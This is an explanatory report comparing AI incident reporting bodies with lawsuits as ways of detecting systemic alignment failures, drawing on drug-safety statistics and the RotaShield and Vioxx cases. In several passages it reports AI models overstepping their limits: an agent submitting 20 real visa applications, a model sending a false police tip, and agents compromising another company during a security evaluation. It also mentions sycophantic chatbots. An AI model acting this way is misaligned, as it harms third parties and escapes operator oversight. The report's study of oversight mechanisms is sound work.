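# Do central AI incident reporting bodies reveal systemic alignment failures before lawsuits do?

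## What an incident reporting body does, and what it would mean to detect an alignment failure early

An AI incident reporting body collects reports of failures involving AI systems from many sources in one place. Some are government offices that companies must report to by law, and others are charities whose volunteers catalogue press stories. Many cannot investigate the failures reported to them, and some that can investigate cannot order anyone to fix them.

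The number of AI incident reporting bodies is growing. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) lists China, the European Union, California and South Korea as having adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI (models that people put to many different uses, such as those behind chatbots) by November 2025. The US federal route is voluntary. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published jointly by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in October 2026, includes notifying the government among its ten recommended practices. The same month, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested an international pilot for AI incident reporting, according to CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI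 incident reporting pilot* (2026).

Supporters expect incident reporting bodies to notice early when a model misbehaves in the same way in many places. Lawsuits are the natural comparison, because Americans have often learned through them what was wrong with a product. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, describes litigation as "inherently reactive and piecemeal". It also describes how lawsuits brought out research that tobacco companies had withheld for decades. Reporting rules have had early difficulties too. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a GovAI policy brief by Zaheed Kara from September 2026, points out that the public learned of that year's AI agent break-ins from independent researchers, AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators, although several jurisdictions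 already had reporting requirements. A reporting body depends on people noticing a failure and reporting it, whether by choice or because they are required to. A plaintiff's lawyer can force a company to open its files, but only after somebody has sued.

### The path of a report

Someone recognises an event as a failure of an AI system and reports it. A clerk or a program codes the report into categories, an analyst compares it with others, and someone with the power to act does so. Information can be lost at every stage, starting with the event itself, because there may be nothing to recognise if no log survives. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, notes that the federal guidance asks developers to keep tamper-resistant logs for this reason, among others.

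Even a company that watches its models closely can take months to notice a failure. In July 2026, a model that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. By Hoefer's account, Anthropic detected this in late September and notified the department in early October. Other failures are found only because someone else has disclosed a similar one. Matias and Zhang (2026) recount in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after agents in an OpenAI security evaluation compromised another AI company that summer, developers quickly found comparable incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed. A user who gets a plausible, flattering and wrong answer has much less reason to suspect a failure than a company whose systems have been broken into.

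People who recognise a failure mostly complain to whoever sold them the product. Wei and Heim (2025), in the longer version of their article, cite a European Commission poll of consumers who had had trouble with a product: 81% reported it to the retailer or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer and 10% to a government agency. The company that receives a complaint then largely decides whether to pass it on. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, observe that AI companies still decide how, when and what to report after their agents break out. Fear of liability affects that decision. In one survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to file incident reports if courts could not obtain them. A legal duty does not guarantee reporting either, since Bommasani and colleagues found evidence of low compliance with mandatory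 reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines. The result is under-reporting, and also reporting bias, because the events people report differ systematically from those they don't.

It can also be unclear who should report. After a workshop with more than 400 participants in May 2026, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, still listed as future work the division of responsibilities among model developers, the businesses that deploy models and their users.

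How a reporting body codes incident reports determines which ones it can link. By September 2023, the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue built from press coverage, held 2,813 reports about 547 incidents (Dixon and Frase, 2024, *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*). With about five reports per incident, editors must merge duplicates before they can count incidents. A second catalogue, the AIAAIC Repository, sorts harms by a different scheme, which makes the two hard to compare. If a reporting form has no field for the model's name and version, the body will file a complaint about a bank's assistant separately from one about a school's tutor, even if both products run on the same model.

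An analyst then looks for a signal, meaning a pattern strong enough to justify investigation, though not proof of cause. Drug regulators do this partly by measuring disproportionality, which is whether a given harm is reported more often with one product than with others in the same database. Analysts usually don't know how much a product is used, so they can't convert the number of events into a rate. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, a 2025 conference paper from Stanford University, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues acknowledge that their own proposal has this limit, because a regulator without usage figures cannot tell whether a product has many reports because it fails often or because many people use it. Comparison is even harder when reporting is split among agencies. Wei and Heim report that 22 US federal agencies run at least 45 cybersecurity reporting requirements, some of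 them duplicates.

A signal can still go uninvestigated if the body that receives it lacks the staff to pursue it. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that administering and reviewing mandatory cyber incident reports will cost billions of dollars over ten years. Wei and Heim add that regulatory officials may not even want the reports if they think a long list of failures reflects badly on them.

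### What counts as a systemic alignment failure

A systemic alignment failure is a model's recurring tendency to act against what its developer or user intended, caused by the model or its training and therefore present in many deployments at once. Incident reporting bodies also receive reports of three related kinds of problem.

Some incidents are misuse. Dixon and Frase describe a fake AI-generated image of an explosion near the Pentagon that briefly moved the US stock market in May 2023. The image generator had presumably produced what somebody asked for. Other incidents are one-off errors, as when a model garbles a date but gets it right when the same request is run a hundred more times. Others come from a fault in one customer's set-up. For example, a shop might connect its chatbot to last year's price list, so that the bot quotes wrong prices even though it follows its instructions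 exactly.

Incident reports rarely make the source of a failure clear. In 2023, the National Eating Disorders Association in the United States took down its chatbot, Tessa, after it reportedly gave harmful eating advice, which its developers had not expected. The flaw could have been in the underlying software or in how the charity's version was set up, and one report isn't enough to tell which. It would help to know whether other products built on the same software gave the same advice.

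Official categories only partly make this distinction. In slides on incident response, NIST divided AI incidents into attacks on AI systems and harms from "misuse or malfunction", so a count of the second group includes both cases where people abused a model and cases where a model went wrong unprompted. The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA is more precise. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or oversight its operator imposed. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor any adversary directed the agent to take it, so the definition excludes jailbreaks, in which a user talks a model out of its rules.

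Hoefer gives an example that seems to count as an alignment failure. An Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. The broken practice page was a set-up fault, but the model repeatedly responded to it by submitting the real form, which makes the behavior look like a tendency.

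However, the federal term "control incident" can apply to a single event, whereas a systemic failure is a disposition that appears across many events. A chatbot that habitually tells distressed people what they want to hear may not cross any boundary its operator set, and would be hard to fit into the federal definition.

Such a disposition spreads because of how companies supply AI. A developer trains one model and runs copies of it for every customer. The instructions, the connected tools and some randomness in the output vary from one conversation to the next, but the learned parameters do not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has 10 million conversations a day and that a fault appears in one of every 100,000. That makes 100 events a day. A user who has ten conversations daily would meet the fault about once in 27 years, and would have no cause to think it general. If one event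 in ten is recognised, one in ten of those reported, and half of the reports coded usefully, then

100 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/2 = 0.5 usable reports a day,

or 15 a month. Fifteen similar reports in one inbox might catch an analyst's eye. Scatter them over fifteen inboxes and each gets one. This arithmetic is the core of the argument for pooling, and it is also why the losses along the path matter so much, since they multiply. Some faults reach further than one developer's customers: Bommasani and colleagues note that a jailbreak written for one language model often works on many others.

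### The rival channel

Litigation in the United States begins with separate plaintiffs, who usually do not know of one another. Each hires a lawyer and files a complaint, normally public, that sets out the allegations. The defendant will often ask the judge to dismiss the case. If it survives, it moves to discovery, where each side can compel the other to hand over documents and testimony, including test results, internal emails and logs of earlier complaints. When many people have sued over the same product, a panel of federal judges can consolidate the federal cases before one judge for the pretrial stages. Most cases then settle, and a few go to a verdict. Lawsuits therefore pool evidence too, but late, and only from people whose injury was serious enough to justify a lawyer's time. A near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, rarely produces a plaintiff. Nobody processed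 the 20 visa applications, for example, and it is hard to see who would have sued over them.

Litigation can provide more depth than a report of what happened to one person, because discovery can show what the company knew and when. The tobacco history in Bommasani and colleagues illustrates both the value of litigation and how long it can take. Medical researchers found strong evidence in the 1950s, without help from a court, that smoking causes lung cancer. The companies' own research confirmed the harm, but the litigation that exposed their conduct did not end until 1998, in a settlement with 52 state and territory attorneys general. Documents that surface in a lawsuit also may not reach the public. Wei and Heim document how manufacturers have obtained broad protective orders and confidential settlements that kept defects hidden.

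Incident reporting and lawsuits also interfere with each other. Engineers can learn what failed from a candid incident report, but Hoefer observes that the report would be just as useful to a plaintiff trying to prove what a company knew. Wei and Heim warn that firms that foresee this may keep fewer records, leaving both the reporting body and the court with less evidence. News of a lawsuit can also prompt people to report old events, which researchers call stimulated reporting. This can make it look as though a database revealed a pattern that a plaintiff's lawyer had already found.

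### The case for a central body, and the choices in building one

Dixon and Frase, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, want AI incident reporting to avoid a problem seen in US health care. States adopted a national list of serious reportable events in differing forms, which made it hard to assemble national data on medical incidents or to see systemic problems in them. For AI, they propose a federated system in which one authority sets minimum requirements, and agencies and non-profit groups adapt them. Companies would have to report certain incidents and could volunteer others, and members of the public could submit their own reports. An independent board would investigate significant incidents, much as the National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes, and AI systems might carry something like a flight recorder.

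Gailmard and colleagues present reporting as an alternative to "waiting for litigation or catastrophic failure". They define adverse event reporting as a passive scheme, run by or with government, that centrally collects specified information from people who must or may supply it. Such a scheme is attractive because a regulator need not guess the harm in advance. The same team argues in Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) that the serious risks of AI systems often emerge only after release, and that private companies hold most of the information about how their models then perform. After reviewing 21 studies of existing reporting systems and comparing 11 systems, they recommend attention to five features: which events are reportable, regular revision of the rules, penalties and legal protection, the mix of mandatory and voluntary reports, and access to the data.

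One proposal is to begin by requiring reports only of severe events and leaving milder ones to voluntary reporting, so that minor reports do not overwhelm the agency. This is sensible for an agency with few staff, but it suits alignment failures poorly because a recurring fault in a model may first appear as many small events, none severe enough to require a report. Early detection would then depend on voluntary reports, and Dixon and Frase concluded from the example of health care that voluntary reporting alone brings in too few incidents to rely on.

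Wei and Heim studied nine safety-critical industries, mainly to lay out the options for designing a reporting system rather than to promote one design. They identify seven choices: the system's purpose; who submits and who receives reports; whether it covers safety, rights or security; how close to harm an event must come; whether reporting is compulsory; whether reporters stay anonymous; and what happens after a report. Purpose constrains most of the other choices. A system can aim to learn from failures or to hold someone accountable for them, but few manage both, because the prospect of a fine discourages the frank reports that learning needs. Regulators therefore tend to run the compulsory systems, while agencies that cannot punish collect voluntary reports, sometimes with legal protection for those who send them. Compulsory reporting does bring in many reports. By one analysis, manufacturers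 with a legal duty to report supply 90% of those in the central database of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices.

Who can see the data also affects how quickly problems are found. Gailmard and colleagues point to RADAR, a partnership between academic researchers and regulators that investigated individual cases and identified some drug reactions faster than the FDA did alone. None of this proves that a central body for AI would be worth its cost. Wei and Heim did not do a full cost-benefit analysis, and they acknowledge that other forms of oversight might be better for learning or accountability.

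### Five dates

Five dates are enough to largely determine whether an incident reporting body identified a given fault before the courts did.

| Date | What it marks |
|---|---|
| First known event | The earliest event that anyone has since tied to the fault |
| Enough reports held | The day the body's own files first contained a signal |
| The body acts | It opens an investigation, issues a warning or publishes the pattern |
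| First lawsuit | A plaintiff files the first complaint that alleges the fault |
| Pattern public through a lawsuit | A filing, released document or verdict shows that the fault goes beyond one plaintiff |

The third and fifth dates show which channel revealed the pattern first, and the second and fourth show which could have. If a body held enough reports years before the first lawsuit but did nothing with them, it succeeded at collecting reports and failed at a later step. That problem needs a different remedy from a lack of reports. Sometimes a researcher, a journalist or the company itself revealed the pattern before either the reporting body or a lawsuit did, as happened with tobacco.

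Four of the dates come from records, but the second is a judgement that hindsight distorts. Once the fault is known, anyone can search the old files for the right words and find, say, a dozen matching reports that all arrived before some date in spring. The analyst at the time didn't know which words to search for. The twelve reports were filed among thousands of others, under whatever codes the clerks had chosen, alongside many clusters of the same size that reflected no fault. If the files held 500 clusters of twelve and five reflected real faults, investigating every cluster that reached twelve would have meant 100 investigations for each fault caught. Late reports add to the distortion, because a chronology of events lists a March event under March even if nobody reported it to the body until October.

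The fairest date of detection is the day on which a rule the body already applied to all its reports would have flagged the failure, based only on the reports received by then. Few bodies have published such a rule, and for the rest it is more honest to give a range of dates than a single day.

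## How drug regulators find a pattern in pooled reports

Drug regulators have collected reports of side effects for decades and have developed statistical methods for finding patterns in them. Anyone designing an AI incident reporting body can look at how well pooled reports have worked there. They worked well for RotaShield, a vaccine licensed in the United States in 1998 and withdrawn about a year later, after reports in a government database pointed to a rare and dangerous side effect.

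### RotaShield

RotaShield, a Wyeth Laboratories vaccine that the FDA licensed on August 31, 1998, protected infants against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhea. At the time, the virus sent more than 50,000 American children to hospital each year and killed 20 to 40, according to *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation* from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* reported in July 1999 that five of 10,054 vaccinated infants in trials before licensing had developed intussusception, compared with one of 4,633 infants in the control group. Intussusception is a blockage in which one segment of bowel folds into another. The difference could have been due to chance, but three of the five vaccinated infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose. The package insert therefore listed intussusception as a possible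 reaction, and the government's vaccine advisers asked for monitoring. The review *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception* adds that the national vaccine database got a search term for the condition.

That database is the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which the CDC and the FDA run together. Manufacturers must pass on any adverse event that someone reports to them. The agencies encourage health workers to report, and families can also report.

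Between December 18, 1998 and June 2, 1999, VAERS received ten reports of intussusception in infants who had taken RotaShield, compared with four involving other vaccines in the preceding eight years, according to CDC's 2004 retrospective, *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*. CDC staff asked the Northern California health care provider Kaiser Permanente for its data, started two larger studies and alerted the vaccine advisers on June 17. By early July they had 15 reports. On July 16 CDC recommended that doctors postpone giving the vaccine, and Wyeth suspended distribution the same day. Wyeth withdrew RotaShield on October 15, according to an FDA notice (1999), and a week later the advisers withdrew their recommendation to use it.

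The files therefore held enough reports to show the pattern by about June 2, about six weeks before the public learned of it. CDC's account of the discovery does not mention lawsuits.

Fifteen reports were not, on their face, more than chance would produce. Some infants develop intussusception whether or not anyone vaccinates them. In New York, before the vaccine, the rate was 51 per 100,000 infant-years, an infant-year being one infant observed for one year. Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses by June 1999, so the number of cases to expect by coincidence in the week after a dose was about

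1,500,000 × 7/365 × 51/100,000 ≈ 15.

VAERS held only 11 reports that fitted this description. CDC officials reasoned that many cases never reach the database, so the true number might be much higher. *Enhancing vaccine safety surveillance* (2001) later compared the VAERS reports with the case lists from CDC's two studies and used the overlap to estimate how many cases each source had missed. By its estimate, 47% of cases reached VAERS, so 11 reports would represent about 23 cases.

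The timing was also suspicious. Thirteen of the 15 infants had fallen ill after their first dose, and 12 of the 15 within a week of a dose, all between the third and the seventh day. Coincidental cases would have been spread out over time. Some of the clustering could have come from reporting bias, because parents and doctors are more likely to suspect a vaccine when illness follows quickly. But this bias would not explain why there were no cases in the first two days.

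CDC checked two other sources, both small. At Kaiser, the rate in the week after vaccination was 314 per 100,000 infant-years, against 45 among children who had never had the vaccine, but the higher figure was based on one child. Minnesota's rate in the week after vaccination was 292. Neither result was statistically significant, but CDC acted because all three sources, though weak, agreed. A pause also carried little risk, since the next rotavirus season was four to six months away in most of the country.

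The larger studies confirmed the suspicion. A study across 19 states found that infants were 37 times more likely to develop intussusception three to seven days after a first dose than infants who had not had the vaccine. The other study followed 463,277 children and found a 30-fold increase. Together they implied one extra case for every 5,000 to 11,000 infants vaccinated. By the end of 1999, VAERS had received 112 reports of cases that began before mid-August, and medical records confirmed 95 of them. Most of these reports arrived after CDC's announcement, so they were not part of the July evidence.

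CDC attributes the success to the harm being unusual, appearing soon after vaccination, and occurring about once per 10,000 doses. Paralysis from the oral polio vaccine, at about one case per million doses, was much harder to detect, and so are harms that develop slowly. It also helped that clinics recorded the date of each dose, and that CDC knew how many doses doctors had given and how common the illness was without the vaccine. A body that collects chatbot failures usually has none of these advantages. Bad advice from a chatbot may cause harm gradually, it looks much like bad advice from anyone else, and only the company knows how many conversations took place.

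### Comparing reports with other reports

For most drugs, regulators lack the usage figures that CDC had for RotaShield, and they have too many reports to read each one closely. The FDA receives nearly two million reports a year from industry and several hundred thousand from the public, according to Ball and Dal Pan (2022), in *"Artificial Intelligence" for Pharmacovigilance*. So analysts begin with disproportionality, which compares a drug's reports with everyone else's. For one drug and one harm, they sort the whole database into four counts:

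| | Reports of the harm | Reports of other harms |
|---|---|---|
| Drug X | a | b |
| All other drugs | c | d |

The *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR) divides the harm's share of drug X's reports by its share of all other drugs' reports:

PRR = [a/(a + b)] / [c/(c + d)]

The *reporting odds ratio* (ROR) does nearly the same with odds in place of shares:

ROR = (a × d) / (b × c)

The *information component* (IC) compares the number of reports that name both the drug and the harm with the number to expect if the two were unrelated. With N as the total number of reports,

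IC = log₂(a / E), where E = (a + b)(a + c)/N.

An IC of 0 means the pair appears exactly as often as expected, and each additional point means a doubling. The measure is Bayesian because the analyst starts by assuming that the drug and the harm are unrelated, then revises the estimate using the reports. Analysts commonly do this by adding one-half to both a and E, which changes the estimate a lot when there are few reports and very little when there are many.

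In an invented database, drug X has 200 reports, 12 of them of liver failure, and all other drugs together have 100,000 reports, 1,000 of them of liver failure. This gives a = 12, b = 188, c = 1,000 and d = 99,000. Liver failure makes up 6% of drug X's reports and 1% of the rest, so the PRR is 6, and the ROR is 6.3. The expected count E is about 2, so the IC is 2.6, or 2.3 after adding 0.5 to both a and E.

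Twelve reports could still be a fluke, so analysts calculate a 95% confidence interval. The standard error of the PRR's natural logarithm is

√[1/a − 1/(a + b) + 1/c − 1/(c + d)],

which is 0.28 here and puts the interval at 3.5 to 10.4. One usual alarm rule requires at least three reports and a lower limit above 1. Another requires at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared statistic (a test of whether chance could explain the gap) of at least 4. Drug X passes both, with a chi-squared of about 45.

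The halves in the IC are useful when a drug has few reports. If a drug has only two reports, one of them of liver failure, its PRR is 50, which looks alarming. Adding the halves reduces its IC from 5.6 to 1.5. A rule that requires three reports would exclude the drug altogether.

The strictness of the alarm rule affects performance more than the choice of ratio does, according to the *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) from the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's drug regulator. If the threshold is too low, analysts spend their time on false alarms, and if it is too high, they find real side effects late or never. EMA advises limiting false alarms by requiring more reports rather than a higher ratio, because a high ratio requirement would miss side effects that raise a patient's risk only modestly.

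The guideline also shows that the arithmetic depends heavily on a shared vocabulary. Regulators code each reaction with a term from a standard medical dictionary, and EMA recommends screening at the dictionary's second most detailed level. EMA allows analysts to combine two terms if a doctor could reasonably have chosen either for the same patient. The AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository share no such vocabulary.

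### What the ratio leaves out

The PRR is calculated from four counts of reports, not from the number of people who took the drug. A PRR of 6 therefore doesn't show how often drug X causes liver failure, or that it makes liver failure six times as likely. Twelve reports would be about one for every 833 users if 10,000 people took the drug and one for every 833,000 if 10 million did, but the PRR would be 6 in both cases.

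The ratio also does not establish a cause. Doctors may prescribe drug X mainly to people whose livers are already failing. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, a review by members of the Italian chapter of the International Society of Pharmacovigilance, criticizes many published studies for ignoring this limitation and presenting the ratio as a measure of risk. It treats disproportionality as a first step, after which someone must check whether the reaction is already known and read the case reports for timing, medical history and other explanations. Ball and Dal Pan likewise write that judging whether a drug caused a reaction still relies mainly on experts.

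A third weakness is that the PRR depends on each side effect's share of a drug's reports, so the drug's other side effects can mask it. If a drug caused every kind of harm ten times as often as its rivals, each harm would still make up the usual share of its reports, so every PRR would be about 1 and none would be flagged. A language model that misbehaved in many ways at once could escape this kind of screening for the same reason.

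The ratio carries some information about risk. EMA notes that disproportionality correlates with the relative risks measured in later studies, although the Italian review calls the correlation weak. A high ratio is a reason to investigate, and RotaShield shows why regulators need other data to do so. CDC's case relied as much on the Kaiser and Minnesota data as on VAERS.

### How much goes unreported

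Most side effects never reach a regulator. Later papers repeat a figure from a 2006 review by Hazell and Shakir, which *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms* summarises. The review used 37 studies from 12 countries to compare independent counts of side effects, for instance from hospitals or general practices, with official reports. Across 43 estimates, the median share unreported was 94%, and the middle half ranged from 82% to 98%. For specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was 85%.

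The share of reactions that get reported varies widely, even among severe ones. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, a later review, cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening condition in which the skin peels away. Of 674 cases over six years, only 4% reached the national reporting program. In Australian data, reports existed for 47.5% of 80 patients with severe allergic reactions to certain medicines and for 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions. With shares this different, no single correction factor can convert the number of reports into the number of cases. The studies covered different countries and reporting systems, so they can't show which kind of reaction doctors report best. Costa, Abeijon and colleagues (2023) have since reviewed research on patients' own reporting in *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse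 drug reactions by patients*.

Losing 94% of events sounds fatal to any statistic, but disproportionality can survive it. Suppose that a fixed share r of all events reaches the database, whatever the drug and whatever the harm. Every count shrinks by the same factor, and the factor cancels:

[ra/(ra + rb)] / [rc/(rc + rd)] = [a/(a + b)] / [c/(c + d)].

If one in ten cases is reported (r = 1/10), drug X's 12 reports represent 120 cases of liver failure, and its proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is 6 whether we count reports or cases.

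Under-reporting still delays detection. If 6% of cases are reported, a threshold of three reports will be reached, on average, after 50 cases. At RotaShield's 47% reporting rate, it would be reached after about six.

Some kinds of uneven reporting also change the ratio little or not at all. If people who take drug X report every harm half as often as other patients do, a and b both halve and the PRR stays the same. If doctors report liver failure twice as readily as other harms, but do so for every drug, the ROR stays the same and the PRR in the example falls only from 6 to 5.7.

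The PRR is distorted when people report one harm more or less readily with one product than with others. Suppose doctors hear a rumor about drug X and report 30% of its liver failures, while everything else stays at 10%. Then a rises from 12 to 36 and the PRR jumps to 16, although no additional patients have been hurt. Suppose instead that doctors attribute drug X's liver failures to the patients' drinking and report only 1%. The database will then hold about one report, which won't trigger an alert.

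The second error is more worrying for early detection. People rarely suspect a drug when the illness it causes is already common, so they often don't report it. The heart attacks at issue with the painkiller Vioxx and the diabetes drug Avandia are examples. *Bias in Spontaneous Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Japan* also lists a bias found in earlier research, the tendency to report serious events more often than minor ones. For both reasons, an AI model's fault would be likely to go unreported if it consisted of many small, plausible errors.

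### Reports that publicity brings in

New Zealand has a well-documented case of stimulated reporting. In 2007 the manufacturer of Eltroxin, a thyroid hormone tablet, changed the inactive ingredients but not the active one. Between 1973 and the change, the national monitoring center had received 14 reports in which the hormone was a suspected cause, according to Medsafe's *The Eltroxin formulation change*, an analysis from September 2008. The center then received 663 in less than eleven months. Of these, 622 came after newspapers and television began covering patients' complaints in mid-June 2008.

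In *Impact of television coverage on the number and type of symptoms reported*, Faasse, Gamble and colleagues compared reports in the month before and the month after each of three television stories. After the first story, the median number of reports a day rose from 0 to 13.5, with the strongest increase for symptoms the story had mentioned. After the second, the median rose from 6 to 18.5, and only reports of symptoms named on air increased significantly. After the third, reports did not rise significantly overall.

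Before the television coverage and the 622 reports that followed it, the center had received 41 reports in about eight months, for a drug that had previously drawn 14 in more than three decades. It therefore had a signal before most, if not all, of the journalists covered the problem. Its director, M. Tatley, believed that the reports reflected a real issue. Patients described similar symptoms in their own words instead of repeating phrases from the news, and in 30 reports the symptoms went away when the patient stopped the tablets and came back when the patient restarted them. Some of the later rise may also have been real, since pharmacies were running out of the old tablets and more patients were switching. However, Tatley could not explain the eye pain and headaches, and none of the three foreign monitoring centers that answered a request for information described reports on a similar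 scale.

A similar change to a French thyroid drug, Levothyrox, had a larger effect in 2017. Amid wide media coverage, French patients reported about 32,000 adverse effects, 42% of all those collected in the country that year, according to *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums*. Researchers reviewed 1,544 patient reports from the regional center in Nice, of which 1,372 concerned Levothyrox. They could find no pharmacological reason for the surge. A center that receives so many reports about one drug has much less time for every other drug.

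Disproportionality partly protects against the effects of publicity. As EMA notes in its guideline, general publicity about a product tends to raise reports of all its harms, so *a* and *b* grow together and the ratio changes less than the raw count. But a news story that names a particular symptom, as the New Zealand stories did, raises only *a*.

### Reports from lawyers

Lawyers also submit reports to the FDA's database of drug side effects, and for some drugs they submit most of the reports. *Alleged isotretinoin-associated inflammatory bowel disease* (2013) examined reports linking the acne drug isotretinoin to chronic bowel inflammation. Lawyers sent 1,944 (87.8%) of the 2,214 reports between 2003 and 2011, while doctors sent 132 and consumers sent 112. Across all drugs in the same period, lawyers sent 3.6% of reports. By the study's measure, the lawyers' reports inflated the isotretinoin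 signal 5.82 times.

The reports may still be accurate. The researchers did not check them, and a lawyer's client may well have the disease. But the lawyers changed the reporting share for one harm with one drug, which distorts the ratio.

Researchers disagree about how much lawyers' reports about one harm interfere with the detection of a different harm from the same drug. Rogers, Sarpatwari and colleagues (2018) found no meaningful distortion of the known signals they examined. *FDA Officials Explain When Litigation Can Impact Drug Safety Signals* (Brennan, 2019) describes a reply from two FDA officials, Monica Muñoz and Gerald Dal Pan, who searched the whole database and calculated the statistical alarms with and without reports connected to litigation. About 90% of the 209,198 alarms appeared either way, but about 4% appeared only after they removed the litigation reports, which had been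 masking them. For metoclopramide, a drug for slow digestion, 65% of nearly 28,000 reports were connected to litigation.

The two findings are compatible. Rogers and colleagues looked at a few strong, established signals, which can be detected even in very noisy data, while the FDA officials counted every alarm, including faint ones. Four percent comes to more than 8,000 alarms, and an unknown number of them reflect real side effects.

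Therefore, only reports that arrived before plaintiffs sued can show that a reporting body would have found the pattern by itself. The FDA's data record who sent each report, so researchers could separate the lawyers' reports from the rest. Analysts could not do this with AI incident reports unless the form also recorded the sender.

### How much earlier screening finds a side effect

EMA's *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010) measured how much the statistics help in practice. It listed the side effects that regulators had added to the official descriptions of 191 products between September 2003 and March 2007. Of the 532 additions, 405 were medically important. The researchers then applied a fixed rule to EMA's own database to see when it would have flagged the side effects. The rule required at least three reports and a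 lower confidence limit above 1 for the PRR.

| Result for the 405 important side effects | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical alarm came before the usual methods | 217 | 53.6% |
| Statistical alarm came after the usual methods | 79 | 19.6% |
| No statistical alarm during the study | 109 | 26.9% |

When the statistics detected a side effect first, they did so an average of 2.45 years earlier. This required a closer look at 1,561 alarms, or about seven for every side effect caught earlier. A regulator with trained staff can manage that workload, which is far lighter than the hundred investigations per fault in the previous section's invented example.

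The result is strong evidence that a fixed rule can find a pattern before experts do, but 2.45 years overstates the typical gain. The average covers only the 217 successes and leaves out the 188 side effects that the statistics found late or not at all. The researchers found a clear explanation for 111 of those failures but not for the other 77. The list contained only side effects that regulators had eventually accepted, so the result doesn't cover any that everyone missed. The study compared the statistics with regulators' other methods of monitoring drugs, so it doesn't show whether the statistics would have found a side effect before a lawsuit did. EMA's researchers concluded that regulators should use screening to supplement the established methods, not replace them.

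Slow reporting shortens the lead. *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions* looked at rosuvastatin, a cholesterol drug that went on sale in the United States in August 2003 and can cause severe muscle breakdown. The PRR raised an alarm five to seven months after launch. If every report had reached the FDA within 15 days of the reaction, the alarm would have come four to seven months sooner, almost immediately after launch.

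Some researchers avoid the need for reports by searching medical records. *Performance of the Self-Controlled Case Series With Active Comparators* used a method that compares each patient's health while taking a drug with the same patient's health at other times, so nobody has to suspect the drug first. In records from 1997 and 1998, the method flagged 14 links between drugs and harms, five of which were not yet on the drugs' labels. But it missed tendon inflammation from the antibiotic ciprofloxacin, which was already on the label, and found that link only in records from 2017 and 2018. The closest equivalent for AI would be to search a company's own conversation logs.

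## Vioxx and Avandia: common harms that reports missed and lawsuits documented

RotaShield's side effect was rare and appeared within days of a dose, so a dozen reports were enough to stand out. The painkiller Vioxx and the diabetes drug Avandia were suspected of causing heart attacks, which are common and which many of their users would have had anyway. Side-effect reports contributed little to either discovery. Clinical trials first raised concern about both drugs, and lawsuits revealed trial results that the manufacturers had not published.

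### Vioxx, from approval to settlement

Merck sold Vioxx (rofecoxib) as a painkiller that would not cause the stomach bleeding that older drugs can. The FDA approved it on May 20, 1999 (*Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*). The trials behind the approval lasted only three to six months and enrolled patients at low risk (*The sad story of Vioxx, and what we should learn from it*). FDA reviewers still noticed early signs of a possible effect on the heart (Avorn, 2007, *Keeping Science on Top in Drug Evaluation*).

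The first widely known warning came in November 2000 with the publication of VIGOR, a Merck trial that compared high-dose Vioxx with an older painkiller, naproxen. Vioxx was easier on the stomach. But 0.5% of its users had heart attacks, against 0.1% of naproxen users, by the figures in Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*

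*COX-2 Inhibitors*, a journal editorial by Drazen (2005), explains why the VIGOR trial did not settle whether Vioxx caused heart attacks. Nobody in the trial took a placebo, so the fivefold gap in heart attacks between the Vioxx and naproxen groups could have arisen because Vioxx caused them, because naproxen prevented them, or by chance. Merck said that naproxen was protective, but to produce the gap by itself, naproxen would have had to prevent four out of five heart attacks. A trial designed to measure the risk to the heart could have answered the question, but nobody started one. Instead, Merck tested Vioxx for new uses and monitored patients' hearts during those trials.

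The FDA discussed the risk at a meeting in February 2001 and added information about it to the label in April 2002. David Graham, a scientist in the agency's drug safety office, thought this far too weak. He told a Senate committee that the new text was not in the "Warnings" section and did not change how often doctors prescribed the high dose (Graham, 2004, *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*). HCPLive describes a later pooled analysis of trial data in which Vioxx raised the risk of a clot-related cardiovascular event or death by 35% on the data available in June 2001, 39% by April 2002 and 43% by September 2004.

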